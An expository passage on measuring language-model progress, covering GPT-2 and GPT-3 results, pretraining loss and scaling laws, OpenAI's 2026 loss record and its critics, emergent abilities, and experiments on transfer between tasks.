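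To get varied text, the team collected pages linked from Reddit posts that had received at least three points from other users. This gave about 8 million documents, totaling 40 gigabytes. The team left out Wikipedia because many tests draw on it. It then trained four models of similar design, with 117, 345, 762 and 1,542 million parameters, and called the largest GPT-2.

The researchers tested the models without any further training, a condition known as zero-shot. In predicting text from eight standard collections, GPT-2 beat the best published result on seven. Its results on other tasks ranged from respectable to very poor:

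| Task | GPT-2 | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Working out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to | 70.7% | Previous record 63.7%, people over 92% |
| Answering questions about a passage (word overlap with the right answer) | 55 | People 89 |
| Summarising news (word overlap with a human summary) | 21.4 | Three random sentences 21.0, best trained system 32.8 |
| Translating French into English (BLEU) | 11.5 | Best system trained without paired translations 33.5 |
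| Answering factual questions from memory | 4.1% | Systems that search documents 30–50% |

The translation result surprised the researchers, who had tried to remove pages in other languages. A later search found only 10 megabytes of French in the training text, about 500 times less than earlier translation research had used, so extensive exposure to French can't easily explain the score. For summaries, the researchers added "TL;DR:", internet shorthand for a summary, after the article. Without that cue the score fell by 6.4 points, which shows that words alone could steer the model towards a task. But GPT-2 also used shortcuts, often answering a "who" question about a passage by just giving a name from it.

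The largest model correctly answered 5.3 times as many factual questions as the smallest. Alec Radford, tested under the same conditions, got 14 out of 100. Overlap between the training and test text seems to have contributed little to the models' results. The team searched the training text for every run of eight tokens in several test collections and found 3.2 percent of them on average. On a test of predicting the last word of a passage, leaving out every example with any overlap lowered accuracy only from 63.2 to 62.9 percent.

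Radford and colleagues called the zero-shot results "far from use-able" in practice, but one set of parameters produced outputs for every task in the table, which neither the Dota system nor the robot hand could have done.

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) presented several samples of GPT-2's writing, of which the public mostly remembered a story about unicorns. GPT-2 continued two human-written sentences about a herd of English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, adding a biologist called Jorge Pérez, a valley with a fountain, and quotations from Pérez about the animals' dialect. It also described the unicorns as having four horns. OpenAI labelled the story "10 tries", meaning that its staff had picked the best of ten. Other samples came from the first try, while a speech by a resurrected John F. Kennedy took 25.

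OpenAI added that GPT-2 produced reasonable text about half the time on familiar topics and did worse on technical ones. It gave the number of tries, which is more than the makers of most robot videos disclose. The scores in the paper are still much better evidence of breadth, because nobody picked the best answers.

### GPT-3 and learning from examples

In 2020 Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI trained eight models of similar design, ranging from 125 million parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion. They were especially interested in few-shot learning, the ability to learn a task from a few worked examples in the input.

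The difference between model sizes was most striking in arithmetic. The second-largest model, with 13 billion parameters, solved about half of two-digit additions and subtractions and less than 10 percent of any harder type of problem. GPT-3 solved every two-digit addition, about 80 percent of three-digit ones and a quarter of four-digit ones. Brown and colleagues searched the training data for 2,000 of the three-digit additions and found only 17, so GPT-3 had not memorised most of the answers.

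Examples helped on other tasks too. Accuracy on trivia questions rose from 64 percent without examples to 71 percent with several, and accuracy at predicting a passage's last word rose from 76 to 86 percent. Larger models tended to gain more from examples. But GPT-3 did no better than guessing at deciding whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, a task that looks easier than three-digit addition. Greater size had made the models more general overall, but they still had gaps that would be surprising in a person.

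Both model families have been obsolete for years. They remain useful as evidence because the models within each family differ mainly in size, which is rarely true of newer products.

### How to calculate loss

Loss is the average cost per token from the compression argument, usually calculated with natural logarithms instead of logarithms to base 2:

loss = −(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ

Here n is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th correct token. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) gives the example of a model that reads "I really like" and assigns a probability to "chocolate". If a model gave three correct tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.05, their contributions would be 0.11, 0.69 and 3.00, and the loss would be their average, about 1.3. Most of that loss comes from the third token, because the model gave it such a low probability.

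When the loss is calculated with natural logarithms, its unit is the nat, which equals about 1.44 bits. OpenAI calls this loss log-perplexity. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 2 means that the model's uncertainty is, on average, the same as in a choice between two equally likely tokens.

Small differences in loss can represent large differences in prediction. When loss falls from 0.91 to 0.76, two values from OpenAI's own record, the geometric mean probability of the correct tokens rises from about 40 to 47 percent, a factor of e^0.15, or about 1.16. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a 100-token passage becomes e^15, or about 3.3 million, times as probable.

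Both figures describe the same improvement. The second is bigger only because it compounds over 100 tokens, and the better model still assigns the whole passage a probability of about one in 10³³. It can compress the text into 16 percent less space. None of these numbers shows which tasks the model can now do.

### Scaling laws

Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2020 that loss falls in a remarkably regular way as models grow. With enough data and training, they found

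L(N) = (N꜀ / N)^α

where L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, and N꜀ and α are constants that the researchers fitted to their results. The exponent α was about 0.076. Doubling the number of parameters therefore multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.076), or 0.95, a reduction of about 5 percent. Similar formulas described the effects of data and computing power, and some of the trends held over more than a ten-millionfold range. Ten times as much computing power, used in the best way, lowered the loss by about 11 percent.

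This regularity let developers forecast the loss of an expensive model by training small, cheap ones. But the practical advice Kaplan and colleagues gave was flawed, because they recommended using most of any extra computing power for more parameters and relatively little for more text.

Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind corrected that advice in 2022, after training more than 400 models. They fitted a formula with separate terms for size and data:

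L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is again the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by the limited data. A and B set the sizes of these terms, and α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

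DeepMind tested the formula by comparing two of its own models. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and had trained on 300 billion tokens. For about the same amount of computing, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with a quarter of the parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives these losses:

| Model | E | Penalty for size | Penalty for data | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 1.69 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.99 |
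| Chinchilla | 1.69 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.94 |

Chinchilla also did better on most tests, scoring 67.5 percent on the MMLU exam against Gopher's 60. Researchers at Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, later reanalysed the DeepMind results and obtained different constants, including an E of about 1.82, so the exact values are unreliable. The broader conclusion, that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of text they used, has held up better.

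The formula implies diminishing returns. Training a model with ten times Chinchilla's parameters on ten times the text would take about 100 times the computing power and would lower the loss from 1.94 to about 1.81. The next hundredfold increase would lower it by less. The formula describes a fixed method and a fixed kind of text. A better design or better data can lower the loss faster than the formula predicts, and the constants for web pages don't apply to computer code, which is much easier to predict.

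### OpenAI's record and the speed-up of 2026

Companies stopped publishing such figures for their best models as competition grew. But in November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the loss of its models back to GPT-3.5. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that most other techniques only harness the intelligence that comes from training a compressor on a very large collection of text, so progress at compression was "key to understanding the arc of advances in AI". He wanted companies to use loss when setting shared limits on how fast they advance.

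The record covers 13 models, all tested on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's own code. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives the main values, from which the other columns here follow:

| Model | Loss (approximate) | Perplexity | Average probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
| Model that began producing new mathematics | 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |
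| Range in which OpenAI expects further "transformative capabilities" | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | 50% |

The loss began to fall much faster in February 2026. Cotra and Denain (2026) identified the change in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, an organisation that tests the abilities and risks of AI models. They fitted two straight lines to the data, with a breakpoint in that month. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the breakpoint and about 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would take nearly seven years at the earlier rate and less than one at the later rate.

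The exact multiple depends on how the analyst draws the lines, since 13 models provide few points on either side of a break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, gives METR's range as roughly four to ten times. Even the low end is a sharp acceleration. The scaling formula would suggest the opposite if OpenAI had kept using the same methods with steadily growing resources.

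One explanation is that AI systems have begun to speed up the research itself. OpenAI thinks this could go much further, and said that an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining was conceivable as soon as 2027. In a less dramatic account on LessWrong, *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argued that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, with plenty of unused computing power for larger runs. The break in METR's chart coincides with a model code-named Spud, which Greg Brockman had described as the result of two years of research.

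The pattern in the record fits gw's account. Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the loss fell by 0.08, about as much as METR's fitted line implies for all of 2022 through 2025. OpenAI therefore made almost no net progress in pretraining between GPT-4 and the end of 2025, and a company that has progressed so little for so long can improve quickly by catching up.

Anthropic's figures help to separate the explanations. On 4 December 2026 the company published its own loss curve in an article by Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer and the first author of the 2020 scaling laws paper. According to Techkoll, METR found that Anthropic's loss had also fallen faster in 2026, but that the acceleration was smaller than OpenAI's. Part of the reason may be that Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was nearly flat. This supports the idea that much of OpenAI's acceleration was catching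 up, but it does not explain why Anthropic, which had no comparable stall, also sped up somewhat. The two companies used different test texts, so their values are not directly comparable.

### Doubts about the test text

A loss figure applies to one text, split into tokens in one particular way. The program that splits the text, the tokenizer, is part of the model's design. Suppose a tokenizer splits a file into 1,000 tokens and a model's loss is 0.91 nats per token, or 910 nats in total. If a new tokenizer splits the same file into 900 longer tokens and the model predicts the file exactly as well as before, the loss per token rises to 1.01 nats because the same total is divided by fewer tokens.

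OpenAI switched to a new tokenizer with GPT-4o in 2024. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports a concern that the chart may not correct for this. If it doesn't, and if the new tokenizer produces longer tokens, the flat stretch after GPT-4 would hide some progress. The 2024 switch could not by itself produce a sudden improvement in 2026. Researchers can avoid the problem by dividing the total prediction error by the number of characters or bytes, which does not depend on the tokenizer.

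The choice of text is a more serious weakness. OpenAI conceded that the amount of held-out code was small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the shape of the chart might be an artefact of the measurement. Critics have also pointed out that recent models train on more code than earlier ones. This would make loss on code fall faster than loss on other kinds of writing, so the chart would exaggerate the models' general improvement.

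Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) objected to measuring loss on one body of text and assuming that the result applies to others. Their test collection, Paloma, measures loss separately on 546 kinds of English text and code, including individual Reddit communities and programming languages. OpenAI has not published a comparable breakdown for its record.

Outsiders can check this with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov measured the prediction error of 19 such models on nine collections of recent text, grouped into web pages, code and miscellaneous writing. All the text was newer than the models' training data, which rules out contamination, and Ivanov corrected for differences between tokenizers. Results on the three groups correlated strongly, and Ivanov's conclusions barely changed with the choice of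 group. This makes it less likely that the focus on code distorted OpenAI's chart much, though OpenAI may have shifted its training towards code more than the makers of the open models did.

### From loss to capability

Models with about the same loss can differ in general capability, so lower loss does not amount to greater general capability. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that recorded loss differs little between OpenAI's GPT-4, from March 2023, and GPT-5.2, from almost three years later. Anyone who has used both would say that GPT-5.2 is more capable.

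GPT-4o, released in May 2024, answered questions immediately. The reasoning model o3, released in April 2025, was trained with far more reinforcement learning and wrote out long chains of intermediate steps before answering. By OpenAI's figures, GPT-4o solved about 9 percent of the problems on a difficult American mathematics exam, and o3 solved about 92 percent. On a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o scored about 54 percent and o3 about 83 percent. GPT-4.5, a much larger model that did not reason before answering, scored about 37 percent on the mathematics exam and 71 percent on the science questions. Scaling up pretraining improved scores on both tests, but reasoning improved them considerably more, especially in mathematics.

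Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that developers measure pretraining loss on the raw model, before reinforcement learning teaches it to solve science problems, write code and be a useful assistant. According to Techkoll, Kaplan observed that large-scale reinforcement learning brought big gains in capability with almost no change in loss. He still regards loss as an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he objects to using it alone to set limits.

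Ivanov estimated how much capability rises when loss stays the same. The capability measure was the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number. Ivanov fitted a formula of the form

score = a + b × loss + c × release date

to the 19 open models, which date from January 2025 to July 2026 and range from 8 billion to a trillion parameters. The coefficient c gives the yearly gain among models with equal loss. It came to 6.9 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 4.8 to 9.0. The best open models were improving by 13.3 points a year in total, so about 52 percent of that pace remained after accounting for loss. The uncertainty in that share runs from 35 to 75 percent.

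These results support both sides. Models with lower loss scored higher, and loss and release date together accounted for 90 percent of the variation in scores, so the formula fits well. But about half of the progress came from something other than better prediction. The coefficient c includes every change over 18 months apart from loss, such as reinforcement learning, longer reasoning, and perhaps training data that taught useful skills without improving prediction of Ivanov's texts. Ivanov also warned that the estimate might not apply to the leading closed models.

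In 2026, by contrast, loss at OpenAI began to fall about seven times as fast, but according to Techkoll neither the Epoch index nor METR's own index shows a break at that time. On 5 December three METR researchers suggested that models also differ in how much they gain from writing more before they answer. Both indices let models write at length. Capability could have risen from 2023 to 2025 mainly because models learned to use long reasoning, while in 2026 more of the improvement could have come from better prediction, with the total rising at a similar pace. METR published this as a hypothesis in a research note, which receives less review than its reports.

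OpenAI's milestone at a loss of 0.76 needs the same care, because the mathematics did not come from a raw pretrained model completing text. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took computing equivalent to about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's most powerful subscription service. Better pretraining may have been necessary, since post-training builds on a pretrained model. Raschka says that pretraining equips a model with knowledge, post-training gives access to it, and the harness lets the model apply it. That account is plausible, but a comparison that shows only the pretrained model's loss cannot separate the three contributions.

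Loss also shouldn't be equated with ability for a mathematical reason. If a model gives a correct token a probability of zero, its loss on that token is infinite, and so is its average loss. Ivanov notes that a model unable to write the letter Z would have infinite loss and could still be extremely capable. Real models don't have this defect, but a company under a legal or voluntary limit on how low its models' loss can go might find subtler ways to make them look worse than they are.

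### Whether abilities appear suddenly

Even if loss tracked capability well on average, it might not predict when a particular ability would appear. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google and other institutions called an ability "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. They collected dozens of examples from several families of models, including GPT-3's ability to add. Scores on arithmetic, unscrambling words and exams stayed near chance over a wide range of model sizes and then rose steeply.

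Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues at Stanford University replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from the way researchers marked the answers. Suppose that an answer consists of five tokens, that the model gets each right with probability p, and that only a completely correct answer counts. The score is then p⁵:

| Probability of each correct token | Score for the whole answer |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
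| 70% | 17% |
| 90% | 59% |

The underlying skill improves steadily while the score seems to jump. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 models partial credit for nearly correct sums, the abrupt improvement became gradual. Larger test sets also let them detect some skill in small models that had seemed to have none. In one large collection of tests, more than 92 percent of the apparent cases of emergence involved two measures, one requiring an exact match and the other a correct multiple-choice answer. The researchers also produced apparent emergence in image-recognition networks by choosing a strict enough measure.

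They showed that a jump in a score is not good evidence of a jump inside the model, but sudden changes in a score can still matter. Someone adding up an invoice needs every digit to be right, so the change from 3 to 59 percent is the one that matters to them. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues at Tsinghua University (2024) also found jumps when they compared models by their loss instead of their size. Even with smooth measures, performance on several tests stayed at chance until the loss fell below a threshold, and then improved.

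A language model's overall loss can fall smoothly even when it learns individual skills suddenly. In *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage*, a LessWrong discussion of Schaeffer's paper, a commenter suggested that the loss curve averages hundreds or thousands of separate gains, each with its own plateau and breakthrough. If a model abruptly learns to match pronouns to people, the overall loss hardly changes, but enough such gains at different times produce a smooth decline.

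Nobody knows what a further fall in error will bring, a limitation that Gwern admitted in his own argument and that also applies to OpenAI's chart. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of the industry, remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. OpenAI put the label "began producing new mathematics" beside 0.76 after training the model and seeing what it could do. Pachocki's expectation of transformative capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70 at least came in advance. To test the theory properly, OpenAI would need to name specific abilities before training a model that reaches that range, then report which of them appeared.

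### Where the gains come from

OpenAI argued in 2019 that more computing power was driving progress. Improvements since then have come from several sources, and they affect the loss differently:

| Source | Example | Effect on pretraining loss |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | More parameters, text and computing power | Falls roughly as the scaling formula predicts |
| Better data | Stricter selection of web pages | Falls most on text that resembles the improved data |
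| Better algorithms | A network design that learns faster | Falls as if the model had received more computing power |
| Post-training | Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers | None, because developers measure loss beforehand |

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to separate the effects of data and algorithms. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of training text. They then trained models on many combinations of the two, such as the 2019 recipe with the 2025 text. They compared the models by their average score on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice. Comparing losses would have been unfair, since each model might do best on text like its own training data.

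The study measured the gains from better training data and better model design by how much computing power each saved. Using the 2025 data instead of the 2019 data cut the computing power needed to reach a given score by a factor of 12. Improvements in model design cut it by a factor of 3.7, so the factor for data was 3.24 times as large. The two gains were largely independent, which suggests that a developer could get most of the benefit of either without the other. The 2019 collection held about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to, much like GPT-2's training text. Later collections drew on scrapes of the whole internet and used trained classifiers to select the pages most likely to improve a model.

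If the people who built a classifier to select text judged "improvement" by tests like the ten in the experiment, they may have picked text that is especially useful for those tests. Some of the twelvefold gain could then reflect preparation for familiar questions rather than general improvement. Patel and Han did not set out to measure this effect.

Their largest experiments used 10¹⁹ operations, about 30,000 times fewer than GPT-3. Patel and Han point out that small models have little capacity and suffer most from bad data, whereas large ones may do better with more text of lower average quality. They also think that measuring better algorithms by the computing power they save understates their value. Much of the research on algorithms prevented numerical breakdowns and spread the work across huge numbers of processors, without which very large training runs would have been impossible at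 any budget.

The effect of post-training is even harder to isolate. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* notes that within a few months of one another, as reasoning models arrived, developers used more reinforcement learning, models began writing out their reasoning, and companies spent more computing power on each answer. Progress sped up at about that time on three of the four capability measures Epoch AI examined. The exception was based on WeirdML, a test of unusual machine learning problems in which a model has five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not aimed their reinforcement learning at such conditions. If so, part of the acceleration on the other three measures was in kinds of work the models had practised.

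The LessWrong writer nostalgebraist observes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the 2024 acceleration in the Epoch index was specific to OpenAI, and that Anthropic's models went through a similar one only in late 2025. In each case the pace roughly doubled once. One would expect this pattern if each company sped up when it adopted large-scale reinforcement learning, although the data are sparse and other changes may have happened at the same time.

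The clearest evidence on the effect of scale still comes from the GPT-2 and GPT-3 families. Within each family, the text and method stayed nearly the same while the size grew, and the larger models could do more kinds of task. OpenAI's new record doesn't isolate the effect of scale because it plots loss against date, and scale, data and methods all changed over time. Raschka asked for the same chart with training computation on the horizontal axis. If the 2026 models fell on the earlier models' trend line, greater scale would explain the acceleration, but if they fell well below it, OpenAI would have found better data or methods.

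## Experiments on transfer from one kind of task to another

The GPT-2 and GPT-3 families show that a model can gain many abilities as it grows, but they do not show whether learning one task helped it with another. Researchers can test this with a transfer experiment, in which they measure how well a model does task B, train a copy of it on task A, and then test the copy on B. If training on A is the only difference between the two models, it must have caused any change in the score. A demonstration cannot establish this because it does not test a model without that training for comparison.

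It is difficult to keep everything else equal in these experiments, because training also teaches a model habits unrelated to the skill, such as putting its final answer in the place the marking software checks. This matters most for base models, which have had pretraining but no post-training, because they often ramble or give their answers in the wrong form. Careful experimenters therefore add control groups, such as copies of the model that practise the same game for random rewards.

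Near transfer is improvement on tasks that resemble the training, as when a model that practises the video game Snake gets better at Space Invaders. Far transfer is improvement on tasks that look very different from it, as when the same model gets better at geometry. The difference is one of degree, but far transfer is much better evidence of general capability, because a model that improves only on similar tasks still needs separate practice for every family of tasks.

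### From arcade games to mathematics

In *Play to Generalize*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) looked for both kinds of transfer in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that reads text and images. They trained it with reinforcement learning on two simple games. In Snake, two snakes compete for apples on a ten-by-ten board, and the model had to name the best and worst next moves. In Rotation, the model was given two pictures of an object and had to decide whether the object had turned by 90 or 180 degrees. This training used about 36,000 examples of each game and no mathematics problems.

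The near test used seven Atari games that the model had not trained on. The model's total score rose from 1,253 to 2,251, but 700 of the 998 extra points came from Ms. Pacman alone. It improved at five games, stayed the same at Pong, and fell from 9 points to 0 at Breakout.

For far transfer, the researchers used tests of several kinds:

| Type of test | Before training | After both games |
|---|---|---|
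| Mathematics with pictures | 47.7% | 50.6% |
| Geometry | 44.8% | 57.1% |
| Reasoning about scenes of solid shapes | 54.9% | 81.7% |
| University-level questions in many subjects | 45.7% | 47.7% |

A control experiment with Snake alone makes it unlikely that the model had merely got used to the format. Training on Snake raised the average of the first three rows from 49.1 to 62.3 percent, but with random moves as the "correct" answers, the average reached only 49.4 percent. This check was necessary because other researchers had found that random rewards could improve a language model's mathematics. Training the model to imitate given answers (supervised fine-tuning) on the same Snake data lowered the average to 47.2 percent.

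Another comparison weakens the mathematical result. The instructions for Snake included hints written by another AI model, GPT-4o, such as finding the nearest apple by calculating "Manhattan distances" (the number of squares across plus the number up or down). Snake training raised the mathematics score from 47.7 to 49.4 with these hints, but only to 48.0 without them. Most of the small gain in mathematics therefore depended on practising mathematical reasoning inside the game. Without the hints, the gain on scenes of solid shapes barely changed, and about half of the gain in geometry remained.

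Xie and colleagues also reported that their game-trained model beat MM-Eureka, a model trained on mathematics, by 28.7 points in geometry. But MM-Eureka scored only 3.8 percent on one of the two geometry tests, where the untrained model scored 45.6 percent. On the other test, it did slightly better than the game-trained model. A drop that large looks more like a problem with the form of MM-Eureka's answers than a weakness in geometry.

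In mathematics, the game Snake helped most with coordinates and algebraic expressions, and the game Rotation helped most with angles and lengths. This suggests that particular skills carried over, which is a more modest result than a general rise in reasoning ability.

### Self-play in language games

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained language models through self-play, the method behind OpenAI Five. Each model played noughts and crosses, a miniature form of poker, and a trading game against itself. It wrote out its reasoning before every move and received a reward only for the result of the game. The researchers then tested the models on eight sets of questions, six of them in mathematics. The comparison group learned by imitating 25,000 games played by a larger model.

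| Model | Before | After imitating expert games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0% | 39.7% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5% | 46.1% | 49.6% |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8% | 27.0% | 33.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9% | 25.0% | 25.9% |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4% | 58.3% | 61.8% |

Self-play did better than imitation in every row. The three base models gained 8 to 10.5 points, but the last two models, which had already been post-trained, gained only 2.0 and 1.4.

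Liu and colleagues think habits of reasoning carried over from games to mathematics. Late in training, the model worked through cases one by one in 72 percent of its games and 71 percent of its mathematics solutions. It calculated expected values in 78 percent of games but only 28 percent of solutions, which would fit a model that used the habit where it was relevant. Another AI model classified the reasoning, so the percentages are approximate.

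Attempts to repeat the result have had mixed success. *Stratagem* (2026) reports a run of SPIRAL's official code on Qwen3-4B-Base in which the average gain on the same eight tests works out at 4.4 points instead of 10.5. The score on AIME 2024, a hard American mathematics exam, did not change, and the score on AMC 2023, another competition, fell from 50 to 45 percent, a difference of two questions. The run also showed clear gains on other tests, including programming, where the score rose from 68 to 77 percent. *Stratagem* proposes a rival method, so its researchers had little reason to make SPIRAL perform as well as it could. Their results support the claim that transfer occurs but cast doubt on its size.

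Training on SPIRAL's three games failed more clearly with Mistral-Nemo, a model from a different family. *GameSmith* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) first trained it to imitate a larger model's play, then trained it on the games. Its average on 13 tests went from 43.1 to 42.9 percent. Imitating the same larger model on ordinary reasoning problems raised its average to 53.7 percent, so the model was capable of improving. *MARSHAL* (2025) tested SPIRAL on a version of Qwen3-4B that had already learned to reason at length. The average rose from 60.7 to 63.8 percent, but nearly all of the gain came from two of the seven tests, and the score on graduate-level science questions fell.

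The starting scores are uncertain. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, Liu and colleagues report 73.4 percent for the untrained Qwen3-4B-Base, while *Stratagem* reports 65.8. Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, report 56.4. The model and the questions are the same, so the 17-point spread must come from the instructions, the settings and the marking. SPIRAL's gain on this test was 4.8 points, which is smaller than that spread. An improvement measured within one laboratory is still informative, but some of it may come from the model learning to answer in the way that laboratory expects.

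Molfetta and colleagues trained models on the records of programs that had mastered four board games, including which moves the programs considered and what would have followed. Qwen3-4B-Base's average mathematics score rose from 24.1 to 36.6 percent. In the stronger Qwen3-8B, with its step-by-step thinking switched on, the same training raised the win rate in unfamiliar games from 54 to 63 percent (near transfer) but the average mathematics score only from 74.9 to 75.0 percent (far transfer).

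### From mathematics to other skills

Developers use mathematics heavily in post-training because a computer can check the answers, so it matters in practice whether this training improves other abilities. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 20 models that did well in mathematics and found that many had not improved elsewhere. The training method was the best predictor of transfer. Models trained with reinforcement learning usually kept or improved their other abilities, while supervised fine-tuning often damaged them.

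Those models differed in many ways, so the researchers also ran a controlled experiment. They trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems. One copy learned to imitate a larger model's correct solutions. Another generated its own solutions and received a reward when the final answer was right.

| Average score | Before | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
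| Mathematics | 27.7% | 49.8% | 53.8% |
| Science, programming, planning and medicine | 30.2% | 45.3% | 51.0% |
| Conversation, common sense and following instructions | 45.7% | 21.1% | 53.2% |

The copies improved about equally in mathematics, but the one trained by supervised fine-tuning lost more than half its score in the last row. Huan and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning changes a model less because it reinforces text the model already produces, whereas supervised fine-tuning pushes the model towards another model's way of writing on every token, relevant or not. In their measurements, reinforcement learning mostly made logical words such as "but" and "so" more likely, while supervised fine-tuning also changed the likelihood of many words unrelated to the problem.

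The gain in the middle row should be discounted somewhat, because about two-thirds of it comes from a single planning test. The base model scored 10.7 percent on that test, and both trained copies scored more than 65 percent. Such a large jump after either kind of training suggests that the base model had trouble presenting its answers. Without that test, reinforcement learning still raised the average substantially, from 37 to 46 percent.

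*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) tests more cleanly whether format explains such gains. The researchers trained models to find counterexamples to false mathematical statements, then tested them on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems. Reinforcement learning raised the score from 83 to 88 percent, while imitation training resulted in a score of 82 percent. The base model already presented its GSM8K answers in the correct format, so format cannot easily explain the gain from reinforcement learning. This is still near transfer, from one part of mathematics to another.

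Transfer is also uneven between domains. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) calculated limits on how well a model trained in one of four domains would perform in each of the others. Nine of the twelve combinations improved on the base model. Training on mathematics helped the other domains most, but mathematics gained least from training on the others, and training on database queries made performance in mathematics worse.

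### Does reinforcement learning generalise?

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, repeated the mathematics experiment with a second family of models. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B on the same 48,000 mathematics problems with the same algorithm. Both models got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. The benefits that Huan and colleagues had found therefore depended partly on using Qwen. Overall, imitation did more harm than reinforcement learning, especially to Gemma, which was trained to copy solutions written by a Qwen model.

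Cheng and colleagues explain these results by separating the choice of a strategy from its execution. The chance of solving a problem is then

P(success) = Σ P(strategy) × P(success with that strategy),

where the sum covers every strategy that can work. Rewarding success in mathematics makes the strategies that work there more common. Other tasks benefit if they need the same strategies and suffer if they need different ones, even if the model has not learned or forgotten how to carry out any of them.

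To see whether training enlarges the range of problems a model can solve, the researchers let it try each problem many times. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is

Pass@N = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

Suppose that a model tries a formula in 60 percent of its attempts and an exhaustive search in 1 percent, and that each method always solves the kind of problem it suits. Training on problems that formulas solve raises the use of formulas to 95 percent and cuts the use of search to 0.01 percent. The model now solves such problems on the first attempt far more often. But on a problem that only a search can solve, its chance of succeeding at least once in 1,024 attempts falls from nearly 100 percent to about 10 percent.

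The most common result in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, especially in mathematics, was that models solved more problems at the first attempt after reinforcement learning but fewer within 1,024 attempts. Some tasks on which the base model had rarely succeeded were exceptions. On a puzzle called BoxNet, Qwen's success rate rose from 3.8 to 9.9 percent at the first attempt and from 34 to 51 percent within 1,024.

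Transfer can fail even between closely related tasks. In *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, Pang and Wang (2026) gave a 7-billion-parameter model the code of a function that transforms strings of digits, together with an output, and asked for two different inputs that would produce it. After reinforcement learning, the model solved about 90 percent of such problems, including ones with unfamiliar functions. It usually worked backwards through the code, which is the efficient method. But when the functions also changed the length of the string, its accuracy fell to 6 percent. It often stopped working backwards and listed possible inputs until it ran out of space.

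The model had learned a good method but failed to use it when the problem looked different. Adding training problems with only one correct input roughly doubled its use of the good method on the harder problems and greatly improved its accuracy. These extra problems were less like the final test than the original training problems were, so the improvement did not come from practicing on problems similar to the test. The variety of the training problems seems to matter more than their number. Li and colleagues found the same with games. When they kept the amount of training data fixed, increasing the number of game families from 4 to 23 raised the average score from 59.1 to 63.5 percent.

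### Removing pretraining from robots

Robotics researchers can test transfer by removing the pretraining. Google DeepMind did this in 2023 with RT-2, one of the first vision-language-action models. A version with 5 billion parameters trained only on robot data succeeded in about 9 percent of trials with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and surroundings. A version of the same size that was first pretrained on web images and text succeeded in about 42 percent, or 44 percent when its later training combined web data with the robot data. With 55 billion parameters, these two pretrained versions succeeded in about 52 and 63 percent of trials, respectively.

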